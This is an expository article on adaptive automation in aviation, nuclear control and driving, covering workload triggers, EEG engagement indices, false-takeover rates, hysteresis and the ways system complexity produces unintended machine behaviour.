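# Complexity and unexpected machine behaviour as risks in adaptive automation

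## What adaptive automation is and the problem it was meant to solve

In adaptive automation, the machine itself changes the division of work between person and machine during operation. Engineers and psychologists have worked on it since the 1970s, mostly for aircraft cockpits and later for air traffic control and nuclear control rooms. In a typical case, a pilot is flying an approach by hand while monitoring engine and fuel readings. The weather worsens, air traffic control assigns a different runway, and sensors on the pilot register a heavy mental load. The system takes over the monitoring while the pilot continues to fly. When the load drops a few minutes later, the system hands the monitoring back.

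*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) breaks such a cycle into steps. Sensors and data feeds supply information about the user, the task, the machine and the surroundings, and software turns this into an assessment, such as "high workload". Another component, the adaptations manager, compares that assessment with the current tasks and moves the lower-priority ones to the machine so that the person can attend to the critical one. Once the critical task is over, it restores normal operation. Each division of work is called a configuration, and whatever causes a change from one to another is the trigger, which may be a bodily signal, a drop in performance or an event in the mission.

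### Who changes the division of work

With static automation, designers fix the division of work between the person and the machine. With adaptable automation, the person can change that division while the system is running, and with adaptive automation, the machine changes it. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army by Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), gives a flying example of each: an autopilot that works at one set level, a pilot who picks more or less automation to suit the phase of flight, and a system that adds automation when it detects that the pilot's workload is too high and removes some when the workload is low, to keep the pilot engaged.

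The three categories are less distinct than their names suggest. Vogl and colleagues count the ordinary autopilot as static even though the pilot can switch it on and off. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a study for the US nuclear regulator, use "adaptive" for both flexible kinds, treating an operator's command as one more trigger. The narrower usage seems more helpful here, because a person who has ordered a change at least knows that it happened.

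The amount of help the machine gives can also vary. Andes and Rouse (1992) distinguish three methods in *Specification of Adaptive Aiding Systems*. The machine can make a task easier (transformation), do part of it (partitioning) or do all of it (allocation). For the pilot's panel, that would mean a simpler display, a display that flags odd readings and leaves the pilot to interpret them, or a machine that monitors the panel without the pilot.

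Adaptive control differs from adaptive automation, despite the similar name. A controller compares what a machine is doing with what it should be doing and corrects the difference. How hard it corrects depends on a few settings, and settings that suit an aircraft at low speed can make it overcorrect at high speed, where the same movement of a control surface has a larger effect. An adaptive controller uses the aircraft's responses to retune these settings as the aircraft's behaviour changes. It does not take the pilot's state into account or change the pilot's share of the work. The NASA report *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (Prinzel, 2003) lists adaptive control as one type of automation and separately discusses adaptive automation as a scheme for passing tasks back and forth between pilot and machine. Adaptive cruise control in cars is closer to adaptive control,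 because it adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead and does not measure how busy the driver is.

### The terms of the debate

Degree of automation means how much of a task, and which stages of it, the machine performs. Researchers often describe how much the machine does using a ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan of MIT, which Prinzel reproduces. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital monitor that draws attention to abnormal symptoms covers the first stage, while an infusion pump that gives the drug automatically covers the last. A higher level or a later stage counts as more automation.

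As the degree of automation rises, the person's job becomes supervisory control, which means setting goals for a machine, watching it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. An airline pilot does this with the flight management system, a computer that guides the aircraft along a route the pilot has entered. Workload, the share of a person's mental capacity that the work takes up, may then be very low for hours and rise sharply when the route has to change during the descent.

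Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. A pilot has it when they see the fuel gauge dropping too fast, recognise a leak and realise that the aircraft will not reach its destination. A mental model is the operator's working idea of how the machine behaves. A driver who expects the cruise control to brake for a stationary truck is relying on a mental model, which may be wrong. A mode is a state of the machine that determines which rules it follows and what each input means. For example, caps lock changes the character a key produces, and the typist may have forgotten that it is on.

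### What automation leaves for people to do

In a 1989 statement that Prinzel quotes, the US airlines' trade association recalled that in the 1970s and early 1980s the industry had thought it right to automate as much as possible. The industry expected automation to reduce workload and improve safety. Automation brought many of these benefits, but the work it left to people caused problems.

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe it as a solution that enlarges the problem. Bainbridge begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and wants them out of the system. The designer automates whatever a machine can do and leaves the operators the tasks that nobody has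 worked out how to automate. The operators end up with an arbitrary collection of duties, the most serious of which is taking over when the automatic system fails.

Taking over manual control requires skill that fades with disuse. Bainbridge gives the example of an operator moving a plant's output from one level to another. An experienced operator does this smoothly, in the fewest possible actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around the target. An expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may have become inexperienced again. Operators also usually have to take over when something is already wrong with the process, which requires more skill than running it normally.

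Knowledge of the plant also fades with disuse, since people easily retrieve only what they use often. Bainbridge adds that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, whom later generations could not replace. Operators also need to know the current state of the process, so manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must respond to a sudden failure has no time for this and acts on very little information.

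Monitoring is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log helps little, because people can copy down figures without taking them in. Bainbridge's stronger point is that a person cannot check in real time whether the computer is deciding correctly, because the computer was given the job for deciding faster and weighing more variables than a person can. The most successful systems may also need the most operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

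These problems persist in newer machines than the ones Bainbridge wrote about. O'Hara and Higgins cite the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Airspeed sensors failed, the autopilot disconnected, and a crew that had been cruising on automatic control could not regain an understanding of the situation. All 228 people aboard died. Four years later the US aviation regulator warned airlines that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft by hand, and encouraged them to give crews regular practice.

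### The trade-off between routine performance and recovery

Bainbridge's case rested mostly on reasoning, and early experiments gave it patchy support. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) reviewed these experiments for the US Navy in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*. In 1981 Wickens and Kessel had people watch a tracking task for a sudden change in how the system responded. Those who were also steering noticed the change faster than those who only watched, probably because they could feel it through the controls. Fuld, Liu and Wickens then tried a task without steering, in which customers had to be assigned to one of three queues, and found that people who only monitored were better at catching wrong assignments. However, Parasuraman and colleagues point out that the "automation" replayed each participant's own earlier decisions, so people may have recognised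 their old mistakes. Kibbe and Wilson found no effect of automation on how much people remembered from a cockpit display.

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the studies reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each study and calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved (+0.51) and people's ratings of their own workload tended to fall (−0.24). Situation awareness also declined (−0.29), as did performance when the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine of the studies). This slower and poorer recovery by people who had only been monitoring is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Researchers call the whole pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees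 fall farther.

The damage seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that included this shift, the correlation between degree of automation and manual recovery was −0.90, though this was based on at most six studies. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who still choose the actions themselves understand the situation better. They found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, which counts against the common advice to use a medium amount.

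Researchers disagree about how far to rely on this. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 studies, doubt that such results can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce beforehand, so researchers should study them directly and draw principles from what they find. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off model against another critic, David Kaber, and argues that a mixture of simplifications and refinements can answer some objections to using it in design. The doubts about the evidence are reasonable, since most of the experiments used students and only three used experts in realistic simulations. The general direction of the results still looks credible because it agrees with Bainbridge's reasoning and with accidents like flight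 447, but designers cannot work out from the numbers how much automation a particular cockpit should have.

The effect of automation also depends on what people do with the attention they save. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers' situation awareness fell below the level of manual driving when they turned to other tasks. For partial automation, where the driver must keep supervising, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with some studies finding an unsuitable level of workload and others finding about the same level as in manual driving.

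### The case for varying the automation

*What to Automate* (2013) attributes the unexpected losses of efficiency, performance and safety to the traditional practice of permanently fixing the type and level of automation during design. Parasuraman and colleagues credit the engineer William Rouse with proposing the alternative, adaptive automation, in 1976. Rouse later recalled that when pilots heard the idea in 1974 and 1975, their responses ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule".

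In 1988 Rouse set out criteria for what he called adaptive aiding, which Prinzel quotes in full. The amount of help should vary with the demands of the task, and should increase when a person's unaided performance would become unacceptable. Interaction between the person and the aid should become more streamlined as demands grow, because a busy person has little attention to spare for managing the aid. Finally, Rouse thought the aid would quite likely have to initiate the changes, because the person who needs help already has too much to do. This last criterion separates adaptive from adaptable automation.

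Some evidence supported matching automated help to operators' workload. Bainbridge reports that Ephrath and Young found people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Help at the wrong time can be worse than none. In another study by Ephrath, operators still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer added to their work.

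The argument for adaptive automation is that the level of automation should vary, because a fixed high level disengages people and a fixed low level overloads them when workload peaks. Parasuraman and colleagues describe a pilot who controls a process at moderate workload and hands it to the machine at the peak if necessary. The aim is to keep workload moderate, while periods of manual work preserve skill and awareness. A variable level could also suit individual pilots, whereas a fixed design has to assume an average pilot and so wastes the spare capacity of a very good one.

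O'Hara and Higgins add a reason besides boredom for lowering automation. Operators may do better to handle the steps themselves when they have information that the machine lacks, for instance that a piece of equipment is about to come back from maintenance.

The argument for adaptive automation is attractive, but in 1992 Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated the approach in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit. It works only if a machine can tell when a person is overloaded and if short periods of manual control are enough to maintain the person's skill and awareness. It also assumes that switching between manual and automatic control adds little burden.

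Critics such as Charles Billings and David Woods, who saw self-adapting automation as a potential threat to the pilot's authority, replied that it also adds to the operator's work, because the operator must notice and follow every change the machine makes, often at the busiest moment. Bainbridge had already raised this doubt in 1983 about displays that would switch by themselves to suit the operator. She pointed out that nobody knew how confusing people would find changes outside their control.

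## How the machine decides to take over or hand back, and how that loop goes wrong

How many changes an operator has to follow, and whether they come at useful moments, depends on how the machine triggers them. The machine changes the configuration when its estimate of the operator's state crosses a threshold. It then continues the loop by measuring the operator, who now has a different job.

That last step makes the loop hard to design. A thermostat can still measure the air temperature after it switches on the heating. But a system that takes over the steering because the pilot is steering badly can no longer measure the pilot's steering errors, so it needs some other sign that the pilot is ready to take the task back. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) similarly argue in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* that people working with automation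 often do very little, so their performance reveals little about their spare capacity. Designers also have to decide how long a change lasts and what ends it. Feigh and colleagues note that researchers have mostly discussed what starts a change, even though autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly have caused accidents.

The estimate is uncertain too, because nobody can measure workload directly and a person's capacity changes. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, note that training raises capacity over the long run, while fatigue lowers it. They also cite a long-standing conclusion that no single measure of workload is likely to be of much use. Designers therefore rely on indirect measures, and each kind fails in a different way.

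### Triggers and their characteristic failures

The simplest trigger is a critical event. In a 1985 design that Feigh and colleagues describe, an aircraft that detected anti-aircraft radar would start its defensive measures automatically. Designers can write and test such rules in advance, but the event is only an indirect sign of the operator's state. O'Hara and Higgins call changes in a nuclear plant "surrogates" for changes in its operators, because an upset probably makes the crew busy and more automation would probably help. Such a rule can add automation when the crew already has the upset under control, and add none when the crew is exhausted but no triggering event has occurred.

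Performance triggers respond to the operator's own results. The psychologist Mark Scerbo, whom Prinzel quotes, objected that such a system would be "entirely reactive". It acts only after performance has dropped, which may be too late on a landing approach. Performance data are also scarce. Many laboratory studies give people a second task and treat lapses on it as a sign that the main task is using up their capacity, but de Greef and Arciszewski consider an artificial extra task unworkable on a real ship. In their naval work, the main task produced too few significant events per minute, and too wide a spread of reaction times, for either measure to be used on its own.

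Signals from the body can be measured continuously, even when the operator is only watching. Researchers have tried heart rate variability, pupil size, eye blinks and brain waves, among others. De Greef and Arciszewski see two problems with using these signals alone. The body reacts to a rise in workload after a delay, so the system always measures an earlier state of the operator. The signals are also ambiguous, because someone who works harder to meet rising demands can show every sign of high workload and still perform well. If the system steps in at that point, it takes work away from someone who is coping.

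An operator model estimates workload from the tasks themselves. De Greef and Arciszewski used a model with three factors: how much of the person's time is occupied, how difficult the thinking is, and how often the person has to switch between tasks. They approximated these by counting the contacts on a ship's radar display and how many of them looked suspicious. In a test, 18 students handled scenarios with 9, 19 or 34 contacts, of which 1, 7 or 16 behaved in a hostile way. The students' ratings of their own workload rose significantly at each step. But the scenarios differed so widely in difficulty that the result does not show that the model can find the point at which a particular officer needs help. A model also needs information about the operator's current task. Feigh and colleagues describe getting this information as a challenge in itself, since an operator who had to keep reporting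 it would have an extra task.

Hybrid triggers combine several of these measures in the hope that one will make up for another's weakness. In the naval system, the officer and the computer each classify every radar contact, and the system stores both answers. It treats a growing number of disagreements, and slower reactions to the prompts about them, as signs that the officer is falling behind. It also uses the workload model as evidence. De Greef and Arciszewski tried an adaptive mode with eight members of the Dutch navy, using mainly the performance measures, and report clearly better performance in busy scenarios. However, a disagreement still counts as evidence of overload when the officer is right about a contact and the computer is wrong. A trigger built from several quantities is also hard for the officer to predict.

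### The engagement index

One physiological trigger has been through enough tests to follow in detail. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, wanted to control the mix of manual and automatic tasks with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. They compared several formulas for turning the recording into a single number. The best was:

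engagement index = beta / (alpha + theta)

Each term is the power, or strength, of the brain waves in one frequency band. Theta waves run at 4 to 8 cycles per second, alpha at 8 to 13 and beta at 13 to 22. As people become more involved in a task, beta tends to strengthen while alpha and theta weaken, and all three changes raise the index. In an invented example, if beta power is 10, alpha 12 and theta 8, the index is 10 / (12 + 8) = 0.50. If the person becomes less involved and the powers change to 8, 15 and 10, the index falls to 8 / (15 + 10) = 0.32. Some later studies multiply the result by 20, which changes only the scale.

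Pope and colleagues didn't know how engaged people were, so to choose among the formulas they let each one control the task and watched how the loop behaved. Under negative feedback, the system automated the task when the index rose and returned it to the person when the index fell. If the formula tracks engagement and manual work engages people, this rule keeps pulling the person back towards a middle level of engagement, so the system should switch often and regularly. Under positive feedback, the system returned the task when the index rose and automated it when the index fell. This pushes people towards the extremes, so the task should stay manual or automated for longer. With a formula unrelated to engagement, the loop would behave much the same under both rules.

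The original study had only six participants and reported only the pattern of switching. *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* (Freeman, 1995) repeated it with 36 people, twelve for each of three formulas. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on a target, and watched the computer do it when the task was automatic. They completed three 16-minute trials, with the feedback rule changing every four minutes. With beta/(alpha + theta), negative feedback produced more switches than positive feedback in all three trials. The other formulas, beta/alpha and 1/alpha, gave no consistent pattern.

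Freeman also measured how well people steered. The average tracking error was 11.07 under negative feedback and 12.03 under positive feedback, a difference of about 8%. Technical problems limited these data to 18 people. The advantage did not depend significantly on which formula was in control. This casts some doubt on the index, since the best formula should have helped most if people steered better because the system had measured their engagement correctly. But six people per formula could easily be too few to detect such a difference.

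These early systems were also flawed because they responded to whether the index was rising or falling and ignored its level. If a drowsy person's index rose slightly, the system would treat them as highly engaged and take over the manual task, even though the index was still far below their normal value. Later versions compared the index with each person's average, recorded while they sat quietly before the experiment. The computer recalculated the index every two seconds from the previous 20 seconds of EEG.

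Prinzel, Pope and colleagues used this improved version to test whether the timing of the switches mattered. Of their 36 participants, twelve worked with a system that responded to their own EEG. Another twelve were "yoked", meaning that each received the same switches at the same moments as a partner in the first group, whatever their own EEG showed. The last twelve received a similar number of switches at random. Everyone did one 16-minute trial with each feedback rule, or with the schedule derived from it, while also counting occasional high tones.

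In the group whose own EEG controlled the task, the system switched an average of 68.92 times under negative feedback, or about every 14 seconds, and 50.83 times under positive feedback, or about every 19 seconds. Average tracking error across both rules was 8.55 in this group, 11.06 in the yoked group and 10.45 in the random group, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. More tellingly, of all the combinations of group and rule, people steered best when their own EEG controlled the task under negative feedback. Their yoked partners had the same number of switches and the same amount of manual work, so neither can explain the advantage.

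Under negative feedback, the system was programmed to automate the task whenever the index was high. The index (on the scale multiplied by 20) averaged about 8 during manual work and about 12 during automatic operation, and positive feedback reversed this pattern. Prinzel and colleagues treat the pattern as confirmation that the index behaves as expected, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because much of the difference follows from the programmed rule.

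A second yoked comparison came out differently. Freeman's *Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters* (2000) replaced steering with a 40-minute task in which people watched pairs of lines flash on a screen and responded when the lines were slightly taller than usual. The system changed the pace of the task rather than automating it. Under negative feedback, the lines normally appeared 20 times a minute, speeding up to 60 when the index fell well below the person's baseline and slowing to 6 when it rose well above. People in this group detected a growing share of the targets as the session went on, while under positive feedback the share fell below half. However, the negative-feedback group's yoked partners ended up doing about as well as the group itself. Freeman suggests that the changes of pace could themselves have produced the alertness.

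The EEG data support that suggestion. The index stayed between 5.7 and 5.9 when the lines appeared at a constant fast pace of 60 per minute, but ranged from about 7 to 9 when the same pace was part of a changing schedule. Changing the task therefore raised the index that was supposed to be used to time those changes.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Steering requires constant movement, while watching for taller lines does not, and Freeman had moved the electrodes to the front and back of the head. Electrode position seems to matter. In *Evaluation of a psychophysiologically controlled adaptive automation system*, the extra switching under negative feedback came mainly from frontal sites, although tracking performance was the same wherever the electrodes were. The index probably carries some information about engagement. It is still uncertain whether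 a system that acts on it does better than one that simply varies the work, particularly for the long periods of monitoring that make up much of a modern pilot's job.

### Why most takeovers can be unwarranted

Even an accurate detector can trigger many changes that the operator does not need. Suppose a system checks once a minute whether its operator is overloaded. Over 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours of work, the operator is overloaded for 50 minutes (5%). The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it detects 90% of the overloaded minutes, and a specificity of 90%, so it correctly does nothing in 90% of the others.

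The detector fires in 45 of the 50 overloaded minutes. It also fires by mistake in 95 of the 950 ordinary minutes (10%), so 68% of its 140 firings are unwarranted. The operator would experience nearly six needless takeovers an hour.

This happens because ordinary minutes outnumber overloaded ones by 19 to 1. If the operator were overloaded 30% of the time, the same detector would fire 340 times, and only 70 of those (21%) would be unwarranted. With overload at 5%, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.5% to bring the unwarranted share down to 10%. A system that works well in an experiment full of difficult scenarios may therefore seem much less reliable on an ordinary shift, even though the detector hasn't changed.

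Real detectors may do no better than the 90% figure. Prinzel and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which Humphrey and Kramer used between 1 and 11 seconds of brain recordings to tell two selected levels of workload apart with 90% accuracy. Feigh and colleagues mention a model that predicted whether people were interruptible with 78% accuracy. A detector with 78% sensitivity and specificity would fire 248 times in the example, and 209 of those would be false alarms.

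Hybrid triggers can reduce the problem, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. If two detectors like the first one err independently, a system that acts only when both fire will act about 50 times, with only 19% of those firings unwarranted, but it will miss about 10 overloaded minutes instead of 5. A system that acts when either one fires will miss almost none, but unwarranted firings will rise to about 180. Two measurements of the same person are unlikely to err independently, so in practice requiring both detectors to fire would help less than these figures suggest.

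Zhou and Liao (2022), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, explain that most alarm systems have a low threshold because missing a hazard usually does much more harm than a false alarm. As a result, most alerts are false. People waste effort checking them, and may eventually respond late or ignore alerts altogether, including the true ones. Zhou and Liao propose an alarm whose threshold drops when a worker's EEG suggests that they are failing to recognise hazards. This would give more warnings to the people most likely to need them, but it would also give them more false alarms and add another setting that changes without their command.

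Unlike a false alarm, which an operator can ignore, an unwarranted takeover changes who is doing the task, and there is some evidence that this does harm. Prinzel, Pope and Freeman (2001) describe a 1997 experiment in which adaptive switching improved performance only when workload was very low or very high, and made it worse at the levels in between. An operator probably spends most of a normal shift at those middle levels, which is also where most of the false firings in the example would occur.

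### Switching back and forth

A task can also switch repeatedly between the person and the machine when the workload estimate stays close to the threshold. Suppose workload is rated from 0 to 1 and the machine takes over a task whenever the rating is above 0.60. Six successive readings are 0.58, 0.62, 0.59, 0.61, 0.57 and 0.63. The task changes hands five times, although the workload has hardly changed.

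The usual engineering remedy is hysteresis, which means the machine takes over at one threshold and hands the task back at a lower one. If those thresholds are 0.62 and 0.55, the same readings cause only one switch.

| Reading | Who has the task: one threshold at 0.60 | Who has the task: up at 0.62, down at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Person | Person |
| 0.62 | Machine | Machine |
| 0.59 | Person | Machine |
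| 0.61 | Machine | Machine |
| 0.57 | Person | Machine |
| 0.63 | Machine | Machine |

Hysteresis works here because the fluctuations are small, but the loop can itself cause larger ones, even with a perfect sensor. Suppose a pilot's workload is 0.70 when flying by hand and 0.50 when the machine flies. The machine takes over at 0.70, the workload falls to 0.50, the machine hands the task back, and the workload returns to 0.70. The two thresholds in the table do not stop this cycle, since 0.50 is below both. The gap between the thresholds has to be wider than the drop in workload that the automation causes, or the system needs another trigger for handing the task back, such as the end of the approach.

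When Pope and colleagues tested formulas for the engagement index, they took frequent switching under negative feedback as a sign that a formula worked. O'Hara and Higgins warn that an operator could find it very distracting if the configuration shifted every few seconds, and that physiological measures are especially likely to cause this because they can rise and fall quickly. An index that does well in the laboratory test may therefore need a way to slow its switching before anyone could use it in a control room.

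A minimum dwell time directly limits how often the system can switch, because after each change it has to keep the new configuration for a set period, say 60 seconds. Averaging the readings also helps, as with the 20-second window in the EEG studies. Freeman's vigilance experiment used a neutral zone around the baseline, in which the lines kept their normal pace. This differs from hysteresis because the pace changed at the same edge whether a reading was leaving the zone or re-entering it, so a reading close to that edge could still switch the pace back and forth.

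All these remedies delay the system's response. If a new overload begins five seconds after the machine hands a task back, a 60-second dwell time makes the operator wait another 55 seconds for help. A 20-second average shows only half of a sudden jump in workload after 10 seconds. If hysteresis makes the machine take over at 0.62 instead of 0.60, a workload that climbs by 0.01 a minute triggers the takeover two minutes later. If the workload then settles at 0.56, the machine keeps the task indefinitely and the operator stays out of practice.

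Treating emergencies separately can limit the damage. De Greef and Arciszewski distinguish global aiding, which relieves an operator who has too much to do, from local aiding, which deals with one urgent item that the operator has missed. A hostile missile that nobody has engaged would call for local aiding. A designer could apply a dwell time to global aiding and let local aiding act at once.

There is little evidence on how long a configuration should last. In 1995 Freeman listed the length of the averaging window, the frequency of updates and the size of the change needed for a switch as topics for future research. Twenty-five years later, O'Hara and Higgins still advise only that configurations should last long enough not to confuse people.

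The closest experiments, two of which Prinzel and colleagues describe, switched the automation on a fixed schedule rather than in response to measurements of the operator. In 1995 Scallen, Hancock and Duley had six pilots track a target, manage fuel and monitor systems while the automation cycled every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The pilots tracked best with the 15-second cycle, and their mental workload was about the same in all three. Hadley and others repeated the comparison in 1998 with nine people, who tracked a target and listened for tones. They too tracked best with the shortest cycle, but they rated it as significantly more work. Their brain responses to the tones just after each switch were also weaker and slower, which suggests that they had less attention to spare.

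Short cycles may thus improve performance by making people work harder. But both studies were very small, and tracking is unusually easy to resume, because a glance at the screen shows everything the person needs to know. A 15-second cycle would probably be useless for work like that of Bainbridge's plant operators, who needed at least fifteen minutes to prepare.

### When the person adapts as well

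An operator's state rises and falls with the task, but operators also change how they work once they know help is available. Melman, Beckers and Abbink (2020), in *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle*, discuss what can happen when a driver and a car adjust to each other. They use "emergent behaviour" to mean behaviour that arises from the interaction and that nobody could fully predict by studying the driver or the car alone.

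Their main example is a system that helps drivers stay in their lane by applying gentle forces to the steering wheel. At a fixed speed, this made driving safer and more comfortable. When drivers could choose their speed, they began to speed, which cancelled the benefits. Melman and colleagues connect this with theories that drivers try to keep something roughly constant, such as the risk or difficulty they experience. If the car makes the task easier, they can go faster and feel much as they did before.

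The group then changed the system so that it gave less help above the speed limit. Drivers settled at around the limit, where they still benefited from the steering forces, apparently without being aware of the influence. This solution is neat because it uses drivers' tendency to adapt, but it depends on predicting that tendency correctly. A driver in a great hurry might keep speeding anyway, with less help than before. This short position paper gives no figures for the size of either effect.

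Melman and colleagues also describe a more worrying possibility. A driver who feels well supported takes more risks, the car responds with more support, and the driver feels able to take still more. Each response looks reasonable on its own, but the car gradually replaces the driver, who may then be unready when the car reaches a situation it cannot handle. Hysteresis would not prevent this, because the configuration drifts steadily in one direction instead of switching back and forth.

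Melman and colleagues favour shared control through the steering wheel as long as drivers remain responsible for the car. The driver can feel the car's steering input and push against it. They report that in test-track studies, combining this with software that drives more like a human worked better than either improvement alone.

A more recent proposal tries to put driver, car and surroundings into a single loop. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, suggest that a car should continuously adjust its automation to the risk of the moment. Their framework gives the driver a deficit between 0 and 1, where 0 means fully able and ready to drive and 1 means unable to contribute. Drowsiness, distraction and simple unwillingness all raise it. The vehicle has a similar deficit, which depends on how much of the driving its available features could do. For a given complexity of road and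 traffic, the two combine as follows:

cumulative deficit = driver deficit + vehicle deficit − 1

A negative result means that the driver and car together have more than enough resources for the task, and a positive one means that they have too few. The car should act before the result becomes positive, for example by making a safe stop. With a driver deficit of 0.3 and a vehicle deficit of 0.4, the result is −0.3, which leaves a comfortable margin. If the driver becomes drowsy and their deficit rises to 0.7, the result rises to +0.1.

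However, the car's response can change the driver's deficit. Halin and colleagues warn that raising the level of automation may make the driver less involved. In the example, the car might react to a brief lapse of attention by activating more features. If the driver then relaxed and their deficit rose from 0.3 to 0.65, the result would be +0.05, and an adjustment meant to reduce the risk would have used up the whole margin.

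Halin and colleagues prefer gradual changes to abrupt ones, partly because drivers then have time to update their mental model of the car. Their proposal is a research framework that they have not yet tested on the road. They still need reliable ways to estimate the deficits and the complexity of a traffic scene, and a model of how these affect one another. As a first step, they point to a study of how mental load and traffic influence drivers' use of adaptive cruise control, and how using it then affects their driving.

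## How complexity produces machine behaviour that nobody intended

The loops described so far mostly involved one trigger and one task. A real cockpit or control room has many functions that a machine could take over, and a change in one often affects the others. *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1996) linked many incidents and a few serious accidents in highly automated aircraft to four attributes of the automation: complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity.

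Complexity here means more than a large number of parts. *Pitfalls of Automation* (2011) summarises Billings's point that a complex machine may look quite simple because the operator has received only a partial explanation of it. Billings's 1997 talk *Issues Concerning Human-Centered Intelligent Systems* gives the example of airliners with ten modes for changing altitude, several of which interact with or depend on others. A pilot who thinks of them all as "climb" or "descend" has a mental model that works until two of them behave differently.

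Coupling means that one function depends on another in ways the operator cannot easily see. On some flight computers, for example, a command to fly straight to a distant point deletes the points in between from the route, including any the crew still wanted.

An autonomous machine starts actions by itself, so the operator must work out whether each one is appropriate or a fault. When an airliner on autopilot begins to descend without anyone touching the controls, it may have reached the computer's planned descent point, or something may have gone wrong.

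An opaque machine gives little or no indication of what it is doing or why. In 1985 an engine on a Boeing 747 lost power high over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further, and the crew did not realise how much it was correcting. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled into a dive and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

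Billings also used some narrower terms, which Prinzel defines. A brittle system works well in normal conditions but badly near the limits of what it was built for. For example, a lane-keeping system may follow clear road markings but steer wrongly where roadworks have left two sets of lines. Literalism is a machine's inability to respond flexibly to something new. A navigation computer that receives a mistyped destination will fly the aircraft there, even if the route makes no sense. Clumsy automation reduces work when there is little to do and adds work when there is a lot. Prinzel's example is a co-pilot who has to reprogram the flight management system during the descent, when they should be looking out for other aircraft.

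Adaptive automation is largely an attempt to fix clumsiness by adding help when the operator is busy, but it tends to make the four main attributes worse. The machine starts more changes by itself, and its functions depend on the operator's state as well as on one another. An estimate of that state from brain waves may trigger a change without appearing on any display.

### Malfunctions, unforeseen situations and surprises

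Sometimes a machine behaves badly because it is broken. If an EEG electrode works loose, an adaptive system may read the electrical noise as high engagement and take a task away from the pilot. Engineers deal with these malfunctions with better parts, spare components and checks that detect bad data.

A machine can also do exactly what its designers specified, in a situation they did not foresee. Suppose a system treats a long pause in an air traffic controller's inputs as a sign of inattention and gives the controller more manual work. A controller who stops typing to think about two aircraft on a collision course would then get extra work when they most need to concentrate. A backup copy of the system would make the same decision, so the designers would have to change the rule.

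In other cases the designers foresaw the situation and the machine responds sensibly, but the operator expected something else. For example, the system may hand fuel monitoring back to the pilot when the pilot's workload drops, as the manual explains, while the pilot believes the system is still doing it. An inspection of the software would find nothing wrong. The remedy is a clearer display, better training or a rule that is easier to remember.

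Operators often cannot tell at the time what caused an unexpected handover. It looks the same whether it comes from a loose electrode, a bad rule or a good rule that the pilot has forgotten. Yet the best response may be to switch the system off if an electrode is loose, override it if the rule is bad, and accept the handover if the rule is good.

Investigators can also misjudge the cause of a failure. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a common pattern in aviation, industry and medicine, in which people with a stake in a system blame its failure on erratic individuals and maintain that the system "otherwise worked as designed". The system may well have worked as designed, but its design may not have suited the situation or the people using it.

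### Counting the configurations

Adaptation makes unforeseen situations more likely because it multiplies the number of states the system can be in. Take a control room where the crew and the machine can share five functions, each of which can be manual, partly automatic or fully automatic. The number of configurations is:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

A static design would use only one of these 243. An adaptive system could in principle move from any one of them to any of the other 242, which gives 243 × 242 = 58,806 transitions. This counts each direction separately because taking a task from a person differs from giving it back. The person who gets a task back has to find out what happened in the meantime.

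Testing every transition for one minute would take 980 hours, or about 41 days without a break. An operator who practised them for four hours a week would need almost five years to go through each one once. A sixth function would raise the totals to 729 configurations and 530,712 transitions, too many to cover one by one in either testing or training.

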